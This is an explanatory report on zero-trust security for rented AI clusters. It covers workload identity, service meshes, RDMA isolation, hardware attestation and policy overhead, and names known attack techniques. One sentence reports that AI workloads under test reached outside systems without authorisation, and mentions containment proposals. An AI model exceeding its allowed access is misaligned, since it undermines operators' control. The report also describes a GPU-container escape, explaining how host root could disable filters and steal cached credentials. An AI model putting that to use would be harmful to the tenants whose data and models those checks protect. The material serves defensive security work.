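# Zero-trust security for AI infrastructure, and whether hardware attestation can replace contractual trust in cloud providers

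## Zero trust, AI clusters and trust in a cloud provider

Zero trust is a security model in which no user, machine or program gets access to anything just because of where it is on a network. Each request must include evidence of who or what is making it, and a separate component checks that evidence before access begins. Organisations first adopted the model for office networks and remote staff. It matters for AI because many organisations that train or run AI models rent machines in a cloud provider's data centres, so their data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are held in memory that the provider owns.

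Customers usually rely on a contract to protect them from the cloud provider. Processor makers now offer technical protection through chips that isolate a customer's work from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what they are running. This signing procedure is called remote attestation. Hardware vendors and security agencies disagree about how far a customer can rely on it.

### From the perimeter to the single request

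The older model defends the network's edge with a firewall between the organisation and the internet. Anyone who has logged in behind the firewall can reach a broad collection of resources. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts "lateral movement" among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. This is when an attacker who has got past the edge moves from machine to machine without meeting further resistance. The edge has also become hard to locate, since remote staff and cloud services sit outside it, where the firewall cannot protect them.

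The ideas behind zero trust predate the term. The US Defense Information Systems Agency and the Department of Defense published a strategy called "black core" that moved security from the perimeter to individual transactions, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterization". John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. In NIST's version, defenders assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They try to make each access decision as accurate as possible and grant only the rights that the task needs.

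Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. All communication needs protection, including traffic within the organisation's own building. Each grant of access covers a single resource for a single session. A dynamic policy determines access, based on the requester's identity, the state of its machine and circumstances such as the hour or past behaviour. The organisation monitors the integrity of every machine it owns or works with and trusts none of them by default. It checks identity and rights before granting access, and may check them again during the session. It also collects as much information as it can about its machines and traffic to improve the policy. Rose and colleagues present these tenets as an ideal and concede that an organisation may not be able to implement all of them fully.

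In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which evaluates the evidence, and a policy administrator, which acts on the engine's decision. These components communicate over a control plane, a network logically separate from the data plane that carries application traffic.

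Suppose an employee tries to open the personnel database from a work laptop. A program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine checks the request against the employee's rights, the laptop's software versions and patches, the database's minimum requirements, and current reports of attacks. If the engine approves, the policy administrator configures a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, for instance by supplying an address and a session key, and encrypted traffic starts. The policy administrator can cut the connection later if the session times out or the employee fails to re-authenticate.

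An enforcement point cannot control what happens beyond it, so designers should place it as close to the resource as possible to keep the area behind it small. Rose and colleagues call this area an implicit trust zone and compare it to the part of an airport past security, where passengers, crew and staff mix and are all trusted to the same degree. The decision point also needs protection. An employee who can edit the policy engine's rules can grant access to anyone, and an attacker who takes over the policy administrator can open paths that the policy forbids.

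NIST extends the zero-trust model to rented machines. It advises customers to treat a provider's network no differently from their own, and to place an enforcement point at each application and data source in the cloud. These enforcement points control requests that arrive over the network. They cannot detect an operator who reads a program's memory from the underlying host, because that requires no network request.

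### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers connected by links fast enough for them to work on one model together. Most of the computation happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many calculations in parallel, while ordinary processors, or CPUs, feed them data and instructions. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform is a current example.

NVIDIA describes each server as a tray with four GPUs and two CPUs, and a full rack as holding 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory and each CPU up to 1.5 terabytes, and programs can treat both kinds of memory as a single pool. A dedicated link, NVLink, connects every GPU in the rack to every other through its own switches at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, so software can address the rack as one large accelerator. The weights of a model too big for one GPU are split across many, and the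 model's intermediate results constantly cross this link.

Traffic that leaves the rack travels over a slower network, either Ethernet or InfiniBand (a standard common in supercomputers), at 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second per GPU. Much of it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card transfers data into another machine's memory without going through that machine's operating system. Each tray also has a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that runs networking, storage and security services outside the server's operating system. Storage systems hold the training data and saved copies of the weights. NVIDIA (2026) lists whole racks of storage, CPUs and Ethernet switches alongside the GPU racks, and its standard building block joins eight GPU racks, or 576 GPUs.

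Two layers of software run an AI cluster. A scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to machines. The management plane is the set of tools staff use to configure, monitor, update and restart the hardware.

Customers often rent a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares a physical server with others. The program that creates and separates virtual machines is the hypervisor, and it belongs to the provider, as do the host operating system and the firmware that starts the server. The division of labour then looks roughly like this:

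| Part of the cluster | The provider operates | The customer operates |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server | Hardware, firmware, host operating system, hypervisor | The operating system, programs and model inside the virtual machine |
| NVLink | Links and switches | Nothing; its programs only send data across |
| Network between servers | Switches, network cards, DPUs | Any encryption its own programs add |
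| Storage | Disks and the storage service | Encryption of its files, if it holds the keys |
| Scheduler | The Kubernetes cluster, in a managed service | Its job descriptions, or a scheduler of its own inside rented machines |
| Management plane | All of it | Settings of its own account |

The customer does not always control everything in the customer's column. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, warns that providers often also supply some of the software inside the virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it. A customer can also rent "bare metal", a whole server that runs the customer's own operating system. This removes the provider's hypervisor, but the provider still controls the network, the storage and the management plane. NVIDIA markets the DPU to providers as a point of control that works regardless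 of what the tenant has installed.

### Three parties and their fears

A hospital might analyse patient records with an AI company's model on a third party's machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this mutual distrust as a three-way dilemma. The model owner fears that whoever administers the machine will copy the weights out of memory. The data owner has the same fear about the records, and also fears that the model owner's software might misuse or leak them. The infrastructure operator, which runs the hardware and the Kubernetes cluster, fears that a tenant's code may be malicious and try to break out of its virtual machine into the host.

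One organisation can hold two of these roles. In the simplest case, a company trains its own model on its own data in a rented cluster and needs protection only from the operator. When the three roles belong to separate parties, hiding memory from the operator does not by itself protect the data owner from the model, because the model has to read the data unencrypted to be useful.

NVIDIA's triangle also leaves out NVIDIA. If the remedy is a protected processor, all three parties must trust the company that designed it.

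### Contractual trust and the hardware alternative

Customers have so far relied on contractual trust, meaning trust in the provider's promises. According to NCSC's *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, customers usually cannot directly check the environment their programs run in, and depend on the provider's assurances and on supporting certifications and attestations. (An attestation here is a document about the provider, not a processor's signed statement.) Auditors also examine the provider's controls, and customers have legal remedies if the provider breaks its promises. These protections can be valuable, but they don't let customers see who is reading their virtual machines' memory at a given moment.

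How much a customer has to take on trust depends on the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the claimed security property. The TCB of an ordinary rented virtual machine includes the provider's hypervisor and host operating system as well as the customer's own programs.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. It shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB) to the processor and the software inside the area, excluding the provider's hypervisor and host operating system.

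Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect data while it is being processed. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Whether this protection is enough depends on the attacker, and ANSSI distinguishes four types.

The mildest threat is another tenant on the same physical server, who may see traces of a neighbour's work through flaws in the isolation, or escape from their own virtual machine and gain administrator privileges. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against this threat and recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer.

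A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee of the provider, can start, alter and stop workloads and read their memory as they run. Vendors built confidential computing to protect against such administrators, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection against them on the market. However, ANSSI judges the technology too weak to withstand an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

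An attacker with physical access to the server can read and write the memory chips, tap the connections between components and, with enough skill, extract secrets from the TEE itself. The last attacker ANSSI lists is the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who can obtain a copy of the private keys inside the chip. The agency also includes in this category anyone with the power to coerce a supplier, which in practice means states. Vendors do not undertake to resist either the physical attacker or the manufacturer.

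These exclusions matter because ANSSI's example of a physical attacker is a malicious cloud provider. Vendors built TEEs to stop the provider's employees, but they exclude physical attacks by the provider itself, which owns the building. ANSSI concludes that a customer who considers its provider potentially hostile should change provider or use dedicated hardware under physical control. NCSC is more favourable. It sees no technical security reason against using TEEs, and thinks that collusion between a provider and a chip maker would be extremely hard to carry out, let alone keep secret. Both agencies say that a customer who stops trusting the provider's software has to trust the processor maker instead.

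### Two claims about attested hardware

In January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Vera Rubin rack as the first to offer its confidential computing across a whole rack, covering CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. The list does not include the Ethernet or InfiniBand network between racks. A 2026 article on the rack in VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, drew two larger conclusions.

According to the VentureBeat article, instead of securing cloud systems "through contractual trust with cloud providers", security leaders "can verify them cryptographically". The article attaches no condition to this claim. Taken literally, it means that verification can replace contractual trust, but the article also advises customers to demand cryptographic proof before they sign a contract, which implies that there will still be one.

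VentureBeat also suggests that attested hardware could let enterprises extend zero-trust enforcement over thousands of servers "without the policy sprawl and agent overhead that software-only implementations require". Policy sprawl is the accumulation of access rules across many enforcement points. The agents are privileged programs that monitor each server or enforce rules on it, and they take up processor time and staff time. The article describes the hardware as a way to enforce zero-trust principles more strongly, and does not suggest that it makes them unnecessary.

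VentureBeat makes this saving conditional on the attestation claims holding up in production. The article cites a survey by the market researcher IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that gives some reason for caution. In it, 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots, while 84% of respondents reported difficulties validating attestation. Those figures predate the Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA expected its partners to offer Rubin-based products only from the second half of 2026, so production experience with this hardware is a few months old at most.

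## How software enforces zero trust in an AI cluster

Suppose a hospital researcher trains a model on patient records in a rented cluster that runs Kubernetes. The job occupies 64 GPUs for three weeks. It reads the records from a storage service, and every few hours it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume after a crash. Different software controls each step:

| Step | Identity presented | Policy consulted | What enforces the answer | What the log records |
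|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting the job | The researcher's login token | Which roles may start which jobs | The scheduler's front end | Who submitted the job, and the outcome |
| Getting a credential | The server's identity, then the properties of the running program | Which program may hold which identity | An identity service | Each credential it issues |
| Reading the dataset | The program's certificate | Which programs may read which data | A proxy beside the storage service, and filters in the operating system | Each connection or request |
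| Exchanging results between GPUs | At most a label shared by a group of machines or containers | Which groups may communicate | Network cards and switches | Usually traffic totals |
| Writing a checkpoint | The program's renewed certificate | Where the program may write | The same proxy and filters | Each connection or request |
| Repairing a server | An administrator's temporary role | Who approved the role, and when it expires | A login gateway | The administrator's session |

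The exchange between GPUs has the weakest checks, although it usually carries most of the job's traffic.

### Submitting the job

The researcher logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a token that expires within hours. Every command to Kubernetes goes through the API server, which acts as the policy enforcement point. It verifies the token and checks whether the researcher's role permits this kind of job in this namespace, a partition of the cluster that the operator assigns to one tenant or project. The server then checks the job description against admission rules, which can reject, for example, a job that requests special rights on the host or uses software from an unapproved source.

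*AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a planned shared AI platform, describes a typical set of rules. Tokens will be short-lived and valid only for particular tasks, and tenants will have no access to each other's workspaces by default. Sensitive projects will accept only software images on an approved list. Nobody will be able to both request and approve a dataset upload or a larger quota.

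These checks establish who the researcher is. Kubernetes then starts the training program on sixteen four-GPU servers. The program keeps running after the researcher goes home, so it has to authenticate under its own identity.

### Giving the program an identity

Developers used to store a password in the job's files, where anyone who copied the files could use it. A workload identity replaces the password with a short-lived cryptographic credential for the running program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs the credentials and an agent on each machine that hands them out.

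The operator first registers the job with the SPIRE server. The registration entry links an identity to properties such as a Kubernetes namespace and a service account (an account for programs). When a machine starts up, its host agent has to prove which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, the agent presents an identity document from Amazon, and the SPIRE server checks the document through an Amazon interface. The server then gives the host agent a credential and sends it only the registration entries meant for that machine. The host agent requests certificates for those entries and keeps them ready.

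Next, the training program requests its identity certificate from the host agent. The host agent gets the program's process number from the operating system's kernel, the core that controls memory and hardware. It uses that number to look up the user, namespace and service account the program runs under. If these match a registration entry, the host agent returns the corresponding certificate.

SPIRE's documentation calls both checks "attestation", but in this example neither involves a processor's signed statement about the software it has loaded. The check on the machine depends on Amazon's confirmation, and the check on the program depends on the host's operating system. SPIRE can also identify a machine by a key in a security chip. Even so, this kind of workload identity protects the hospital against other tenants and stolen passwords, but the provider remains in the trusted computing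 base.

### Reading the dataset

The training program can now connect to the storage service over mutual TLS, which encrypts the connection and requires both sides to prove their identity with certificates. The NIST guideline *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) assigns this work to proxies, separate programs that run beside each service and handle its incoming and outgoing traffic. Other proxies control traffic entering and leaving the cluster. The proxies and the control plane that distributes policies to them form a service mesh.

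The proxy beside the storage service checks the training program's certificate and then applies its rules. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish network-tier policies from identity-tier policies. A network-tier policy might allow one range of addresses to contact another on a particular port. An identity-tier policy can be much narrower. It might allow the hospital's training program to read from the folder of patient records and do nothing else there.

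Network-tier policies take a lot of work to maintain, because Kubernetes often moves containers to different machines and their addresses change. A container packages a program with its libraries and separates it from other containers on the same machine, but they all share the host's kernel. Identity-tier policies avoid this problem, because a program keeps its identity when it moves. Chandramouli and Butcher still recommend using both types of policy. Some regulations require network rules, and the location of a request can help a policy engine judge its risk.

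Ideally, each service would authenticate its caller at every request. Chandramouli and Butcher concede that this would slow applications too much, so mutual TLS authenticates the two programs once, when the connection opens. If the operator later withdraws the training program's identity, the program may keep its open connection until that connection expires, unless a new policy blocks it sooner. Chandramouli and Butcher limit this risk by keeping connections short. A connection may last as long as the program's certificate, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes.

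NIST also wants enforcement to be impossible to bypass, easy to verify and independent of the application's code. A proxy alone cannot prevent bypass, because a program might contact the storage service directly. Kubernetes network policies can block such connections by defining which containers may exchange traffic. A network plug-in enforces these policies on each machine.

Cilium, a widely used plug-in, does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Ordinary network packets pass through the kernel, where an eBPF program can drop any packet that no policy allows. The operator can therefore block all traffic except the few connections the job needs. Monitoring tools also use eBPF to record which files a program opens and which other programs it starts.

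The same filters can restrict outgoing traffic. In 2026, AI workloads under test reached outside systems without authorisation, so operators may need to contain workloads as well as protect them. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine research experiments run by AI models to restricted environments, separate from the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights.

Organisations can buy many of these components ready-made. NIST worked with 24 vendors on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35, 2025), a practice guide with 19 example implementations, all built with commercial products. NIST presents the guide as help for organisations with remote workers and scattered cloud applications. In an AI cluster, however, most traffic takes a route that these filters do not cover.

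### Traffic between the GPUs

During training, the GPUs repeatedly combine their results, usually using RDMA between servers. The training program registers a region of memory with the network card and creates a queue pair, one end of a connection to another machine. From then on, it places transfer requests directly in the card's queue, and the card moves the data.

The kernel helps set up the connection but doesn't handle the transfers, so Kubernetes network policies and eBPF filters can't inspect the data. The proxies and their mutual TLS don't cover it either.

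Even the set-up stage is hard to control. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Linux kernel passes requests for new queue pairs to the network card without checking how much of the card's memory each tenant is using. The standard kernel also has no hook that lets an eBPF program approve or refuse an individual queue pair.

Wang and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack that exploits this. A victim was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second when a neighbour on the same card created 100 queue pairs. These filled the card's small internal cache, and the victim's speed fell to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link had plenty of spare capacity. The neighbour gained no access to the victim's data, so the result is evidence of poor performance isolation rather than a data leak.

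Wang and colleagues address the problem by checking each request in the library that programs use to create queue pairs. The library runs inside the tenant's own process, so the tenant can skip or overwrite the check. They therefore add coarser limits in the kernel and describe the result as resource containment, not a security boundary. When a virtual machine controls a network card directly, the host's software cannot check its requests at all.

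Operators can enforce separation in the network instead of the kernel. InfiniBand does this with partition keys. A program called the subnet manager gives each network port a list of 16-bit keys, and every ordinary data packet carries one key. The receiving card discards a packet if its key matches none of the keys on its list, and switches can make the same check. If the hospital's sixteen servers share a key that no other tenant has, other tenants' servers cannot exchange packets with them.

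Partition keys allow much cruder rules than a proxy can apply, because a key identifies a group of machines and does not determine which data a program may read. Linux can restrict which programs on a server may use a key, but the key does not encrypt anything. Whoever runs the subnet manager, normally the provider in a rented cluster, can also change the partitions.

On Ethernet, network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic. The MACsec standard encrypts each link, so every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again. That protects against someone who taps a cable, but not against whoever controls a switch. IPsec can encrypt the data from one server to another, so the switches can't read it. But if the provider's network cards hold the keys, the hospital still has to trust the provider.

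### Three weeks on short-lived credentials

When the job saves a checkpoint, it presents its workload identity to the storage service again. A careful policy would let it write to its own checkpoint folder but not alter the patient records or open another project's weights. By the third week, the original certificate will have long since expired. SPIRE's host agent renews certificates before they expire, and Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, notes that the application does not have to restart.

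Renewal keeps the job running without establishing whether it should still run. *rFaaS* (2021), a paper on running short functions over RDMA, points out that batch systems authorise a job only once, when they allocate machines to it. If the researcher leaves the hospital in the second week, the job will continue unless someone has linked the hospital's staff records to the scheduler.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that each request also carry a signed token for the user behind it, and that every service handling the request check the token. They reason that users' actions trigger all application requests. This assumption fits a website better than a program that has been running unattended for two weeks.

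An operator could delete the job's registration entry instead. The program would then lose access to storage once its current certificate and connections expired. It could keep computing with records already in memory, and its RDMA connections would stay open because they do not depend on the certificate. To stop the program completely, the operator has to end the job through the scheduler.

Over three weeks, some part of the cluster is also likely to fail and need repair. Many systems give administrators permanent accounts with full rights, which makes those accounts valuable to attackers. With just-in-time access, an administrator usually has no such rights. To repair a server, they request a role for that specific task, a colleague or an automatic rule approves it, and a login gateway issues a credential that expires soon and records the session. Just-in-time access reduces the damage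 from a stolen account, though an administrator with an approved role can still misuse it.

### The Isambard supercomputers

The University of Bristol applies many of these ideas in its Isambard supercomputers, which serve researchers across the UK. The largest part, the second phase of Isambard-AI, has 1,320 servers with a total of 5,280 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the security design.

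Slides by Alam and colleagues show the Isambard service divided into separate zones for user access, site-wide services, security services and the data centres that contain the computers. The design also separates identity from access, so a researcher's home institution can confirm who the researcher is, while roles in the Isambard system determine what they may do there.

After logging in, users receive short-lived tokens for their roles and short-lived certificates for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. An ordinary SSH key, by contrast, usually works until someone removes it. Administrators' roles also expire, and the design includes logging and kill switches to cut off access.

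The system now has thousands of users across the wider national programme. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, a portal sets up accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of a project's approval. The university has published its SSH certificate software as open source, and other organisations reuse parts of the system.

The design is strongest where people enter the system. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that encryption of supercomputer networks and file systems is not yet widespread, so a user whose identity has been carefully checked may still send unencrypted data between servers.

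*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) examines how to separate tenants' network traffic on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The team installed Kubernetes on a reserved group of servers as an evaluation, not a production service. Its purposes included analysing medical data under strict rules and hosting AI models for several groups of users. Cilium kept the tenants' ordinary traffic apart but had little effect on RDMA traffic over Slingshot, the supercomputer's high-speed network.

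Slingshot partitions the network by giving each job a number, called a virtual network identifier. The network card attaches this number to the job's packets, and the switches deliver them only to members of the group that shares it. But by default, containers on one server share access to its network cards, so the system cannot distinguish one tenant's container from another's.

Watson and colleagues adopted a fix from earlier research that ties each number to a container's network namespace, the kernel's record of that container's separate network environment. Programs inside the container cannot change this record.

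In their tests of the separation, containers with the same number could communicate within one server and between servers. When the team changed the number on one side, communication stopped. In a preliminary attack test, they gave a third container a victim's number and service identifier. It still could not open a connection because it was in the wrong network namespace. The isolation itself added no meaningful delay.

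The evaluation also showed that finished jobs kept their numbers, which would eventually have exhausted the supply, so the team set the system to delete old jobs automatically. Each isolated container also used one of only three hardware slots available to users on a network card. A more serious weakness is that containers needing Slingshot had to run in a namespace that permits privileged access to the host. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a broad attack surface and undermines the isolation they were trying to achieve.

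### An escape from a GPU container

GPU containers are hard to separate from the host even without Slingshot, because they need the host's GPU drivers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to those drivers, and it runs a highly privileged set-up program on the host each time a GPU container starts.

*NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this process, CVE-2025-23266, which has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious container could make the set-up program run the attacker's code, giving the attacker full administrator ("root") rights on the host. The flaw affected versions of the toolkit up to and including 1.17.7. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA through the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin in July.

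Wiz demonstrated the escape but did not claim to have used it to steal data from a cloud provider. In the vulnerability record published by MITRE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation as of 18 July 2025 but rated the potential technical impact as "total". Wiz had already found a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024. It had also shown that comparable container escapes gave access to customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

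The checks in the hospital's cluster would not necessarily have stopped such an attack. A paying customer with a valid token could submit the malicious container as an ordinary job, without making any forbidden network connection. A list of approved software images would help a company that runs only its own code, but it is much less useful to a provider whose customers bring their own containers.

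With root access to the host, the attacker could bypass most of the enforcement points. They could switch off the eBPF filters, read the training program's memory and copy the certificates and keys that SPIRE's host agent caches. They could then impersonate the hospital's training program to the storage service, and their requests would look legitimate in the service's log.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends at least one stronger form of isolation, such as virtual machines. An attacker who escaped from a container would reach only the virtual machine around it, which can be reserved for one customer's work. An ordinary virtual machine would still not protect the patient records from the provider's own administrators, because they control the hypervisor that runs it.

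## What software-only enforcement costs in agents, proxies and policies

The proxies, filters and identity agents in the hospital's cluster run on the same servers as its training job and take up processor time. Staff have to keep their rules correct as the cluster changes. Several run with high privileges, so a fault in one can crash a server or expose everything on it. VentureBeat gives no figure for the "policy sprawl and agent overhead" that attested hardware might save, but researchers have measured parts of both.

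### Processor time and delay

Encrypting connections adds little delay by itself. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, tested mutual TLS on a Kubernetes cluster of rented virtual machines with eight virtual processors each. A load generator sent web requests to a test server, which waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work. When the two programs handled mutual TLS themselves, the 99th-percentile latency (the delay that only 1% of requests exceed) rose by at most 3%. Processor and memory use rose by up to 100%, though from a low base. Without mutual TLS, the two programs together used only 0.2 of a processor core at 3,200 requests per second.

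The delay grew much more when a service mesh took over the encryption. These are the increases for traffic between servers at 3,200 requests per second, from a starting latency of 220 milliseconds:

| Service mesh | Where the proxy runs | Added 99th-percentile latency | Extra processor cores, both ends together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Beside each program | 370 ms | 1.48 |
| Linkerd | Beside each program | 80 ms | 0.37 |
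| Cilium | Once per server | 220 ms | 0.13 |
| Istio Ambient | Once per server | 30 ms | 0.47 |

Most of the starting latency is an artificial wait, so milliseconds are a better guide than percentages. Red Hat, which employs one of the authors, partly supported the research.

Mutual TLS accounts for little of Istio's delay. In a separate test at full load, Istio cut requests per second by 95%, and switching off mutual TLS barely helped. When Bremler Barr and colleagues also stopped the proxy from reading the contents of each web request, throughput rose nearly fivefold.

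Zhu, She and colleagues (2023) broke down the overhead of Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses, in *Dissecting Overheads of Service Mesh Sidecars*. On 32-core servers, they ran an online shop with 11 services and a hotel booking site with 17, close to the highest load the machines could sustain. The proxies raised latency by up to 61% and processor use by up to 92% when they only passed data along, and by up to 269% and 163% when they read every request.

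To read a request, a proxy has to parse a stream of bytes into a structured message, and the receiving program then parses it again. In a test with 30,000 small messages per second, parsing accounted for 63–77% of a proxy's overhead. A proxy that only passed data along added 41 microseconds of delay and used 3.35 virtual cores, while one that read gRPC, a common format for calls between programs, added 192 microseconds and used 13.36 virtual cores.

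Operators accept this overhead because some rules depend on what a request contains. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) gives the example of a login service that needs to look up existing users. The service that holds the user records accepts both lookups and requests to create accounts on the same port. A rule based on addresses and ports can't distinguish them, so an attacker who takes over the login service could create an account and return through it later. A rule that checks the contents of requests can block this. In tests with Cilium, request-level checks roughly tripled both latency and processor use compared with connection-level checks.

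Newer designs are meant to keep precise rules without a separate proxy beside every program, but their measured performance varies widely. *MANATEE* (2026), a paper on a platform for mobile-network software, compares several meshes. Istio Ambient performed 11% worse than no mesh under bursts of traffic and was 53% slower when traffic rose in steps. Cilium was faster than no mesh in both tests, whereas Bremler Barr and colleagues found that it doubled latency. Operators would have to test a mesh on their own cluster, with the features they intend to use.

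Other researchers propose moving the checks. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) describes Beeline, which enforces request-level rules in the kernel, and reports lower latency and higher throughput. Mostafaei and Van Liempd put the check in a library inside the receiving program, which has to read the request anyway. On a single eight-core machine, this gave the lowest latency of the four set-ups they compared.

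Zhu and colleagues warned that a malicious application could bypass a proxy that runs inside its own process. Checking at the receiving end reduces this problem, because an attacker in the login service still has to pass the user service's check. An attacker who takes over the user service could turn off its check, but would already control the records it protects.

Host agents that monitor programs through eBPF can add less overhead than proxies, depending on what they record. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested three workloads on a 24-core Linux server. They hooked system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. With the lowest-overhead type of hook, recording new network connections increased processor time by 0.76%, recording new processes by 1.15%, and recording new files by 8.12%. Adding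 a second hook to show whether the kernel allowed each operation roughly doubles the work per event.

Blocking unwanted operations adds similar overhead. *GoLeash* (2025) describes a tool that restricts what a program's components may do, to defend against malicious third-party code. The tool increased processor time per request by 1.3–5.1% across five services. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a simple check on opening a file added about 240 nanoseconds to an operation that otherwise took 1,318 nanoseconds. Working out the file's full path accounted for about 70% of the added time.

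Complete monitoring systems record many more events than these small tests did. Houssel and colleagues found that eAudit, which watches 81 system calls, increased processor time by 5.9% in the network workload and 12% in the file workload, and lost no events. CamFlow, which also builds a graph of how files, programs and connections relate, increased processor time by 55% and 45%, and still lost about 95% of events in two of the three workloads.

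None of these tests measured GPU training or inference. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that keeps users' data apart while one AI model serves many people. The paper reports that, on NVIDIA A800 GPUs, the system lowered the highest request rate the server could sustain at the same latency target by up to 5%. The system tracks how data moves through the GPU's computations, so the result doesn't predict the overhead of a proxy or mutual TLS.

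The other measurements still allow a rough estimate. If a chatbot takes two seconds to answer and the request passes through two proxies that each add 192 microseconds, the added delay is about 0.02% of the total, although queues could make it much longer on an overloaded server. The proxies would probably affect the hospital's training job even less, because most of its traffic uses RDMA and bypasses them. File monitoring could slow the job more, because reading millions of small medical images takes processor time, and the GPUs would have to wait if the processors fell behind.

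### Keeping the policies correct

A cluster with 200 services has 39,800 possible connections, since each service could contact any of the other 199. If the system refuses connections by default, operators only need to write rules for the connections that the services use.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd's test application had 37 services with 1,332 possible connections between them. Permitting only the necessary connections took 126 policies, or about 3.4 per service. At the same rate, 200 services would need about 680 policies. Each policy also listed the operations it allowed, so a change to one service could require changes to several policies.

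Grouping services by role reduces the number of rules. If the 200 services fall into ten roles with 20 services each, the operator has at most 100 rules to consider, 90 for traffic from one role to another and ten for traffic within a role. Many of those would be unnecessary, so the operator might need only 15 or 20.

Access rules based on roles are less precise. Suppose 20 projects each have one workload in the "training job" role and one in the "dataset store" role. The training jobs need only 20 connections, each to its own project's data, but a rule that lets training jobs read dataset stores permits all 400 combinations. The extra 380 would let training jobs from the other 19 projects read the hospital's patient records.

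The operator can fix this by adding a condition that the training job and the dataset store have the same project label. One rule then permits exactly the 20 necessary connections. However, someone has to assign 40 labels correctly and prevent tenants from changing them, and a single wrong label could open the patient records to another project.

Published Kubernetes applications often contain mistakes of this kind. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source applications from six organisations in a test cluster and compared each application's declared network settings with its behaviour. They found 634 misconfigurations in 259 of the applications. The most common problem, a lack of active network policies, affected 241 applications. Without these policies, Kubernetes by default lets every container contact every other.

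The tests also found 57 label collisions, in which unrelated parts of the system shared a label. Kubernetes doesn't prevent this. In the monitoring software Thanos, for instance, two components had the same label, so an attacker inside one could receive requests meant for the other. In 188 cases, a program listened on a port that its configuration file did not mention, so an operator who wrote policies from that file would not know about the port.

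Bufalino and colleagues then enabled the network policies in the 101 applications that included them. In 18, other programs in the cluster could still reach misconfigured ports. Some of the 101 had no misconfigured ports to begin with, and Bufalino and colleagues conclude that the policies did not fix the problem in most cases. Some policies were too loose, and others were strict but applied to containers that used the host's network directly, where Kubernetes network policies have no effect. Developers sometimes choose host networking for machine learning because it is faster, so AI clusters may be especially prone to this mistake.

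These results describe default settings, which a careful organisation would tighten before use. Applications that organisations had configured for their own use averaged 1.11 misconfigurations, compared with 3.35 for those meant for sharing and 4.44 for those in the production category. Bufalino and colleagues also tested new installations in empty clusters, so they did not measure how policies age.

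Policies are likely to become looser over time, because people soon complain when a missing rule breaks an application, but an unnecessary rule causes no visible problem. Such a rule can remain for years after the service that needed it has gone. Finding it requires regularly comparing the rules with real traffic, and even then a connection that nobody has used for three months may be either obsolete or the route to the backups.

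### The risk from privileged host agents

A security agent that monitors a whole server needs access to every program on it. Some agents get this access by installing a kernel module, which can read and change any memory that the kernel can. The agent therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base. So does the vendor's update service, because whoever controls it can change what the agent does on every customer's machine.

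On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread outage. The update was a new detection file for Falcon, the company's host agent, on Windows. The file contained data rather than program code, but it caused the part of Falcon that runs in the Windows kernel to read memory outside its permitted range. An error like this in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but in the kernel it crashed the whole computer.

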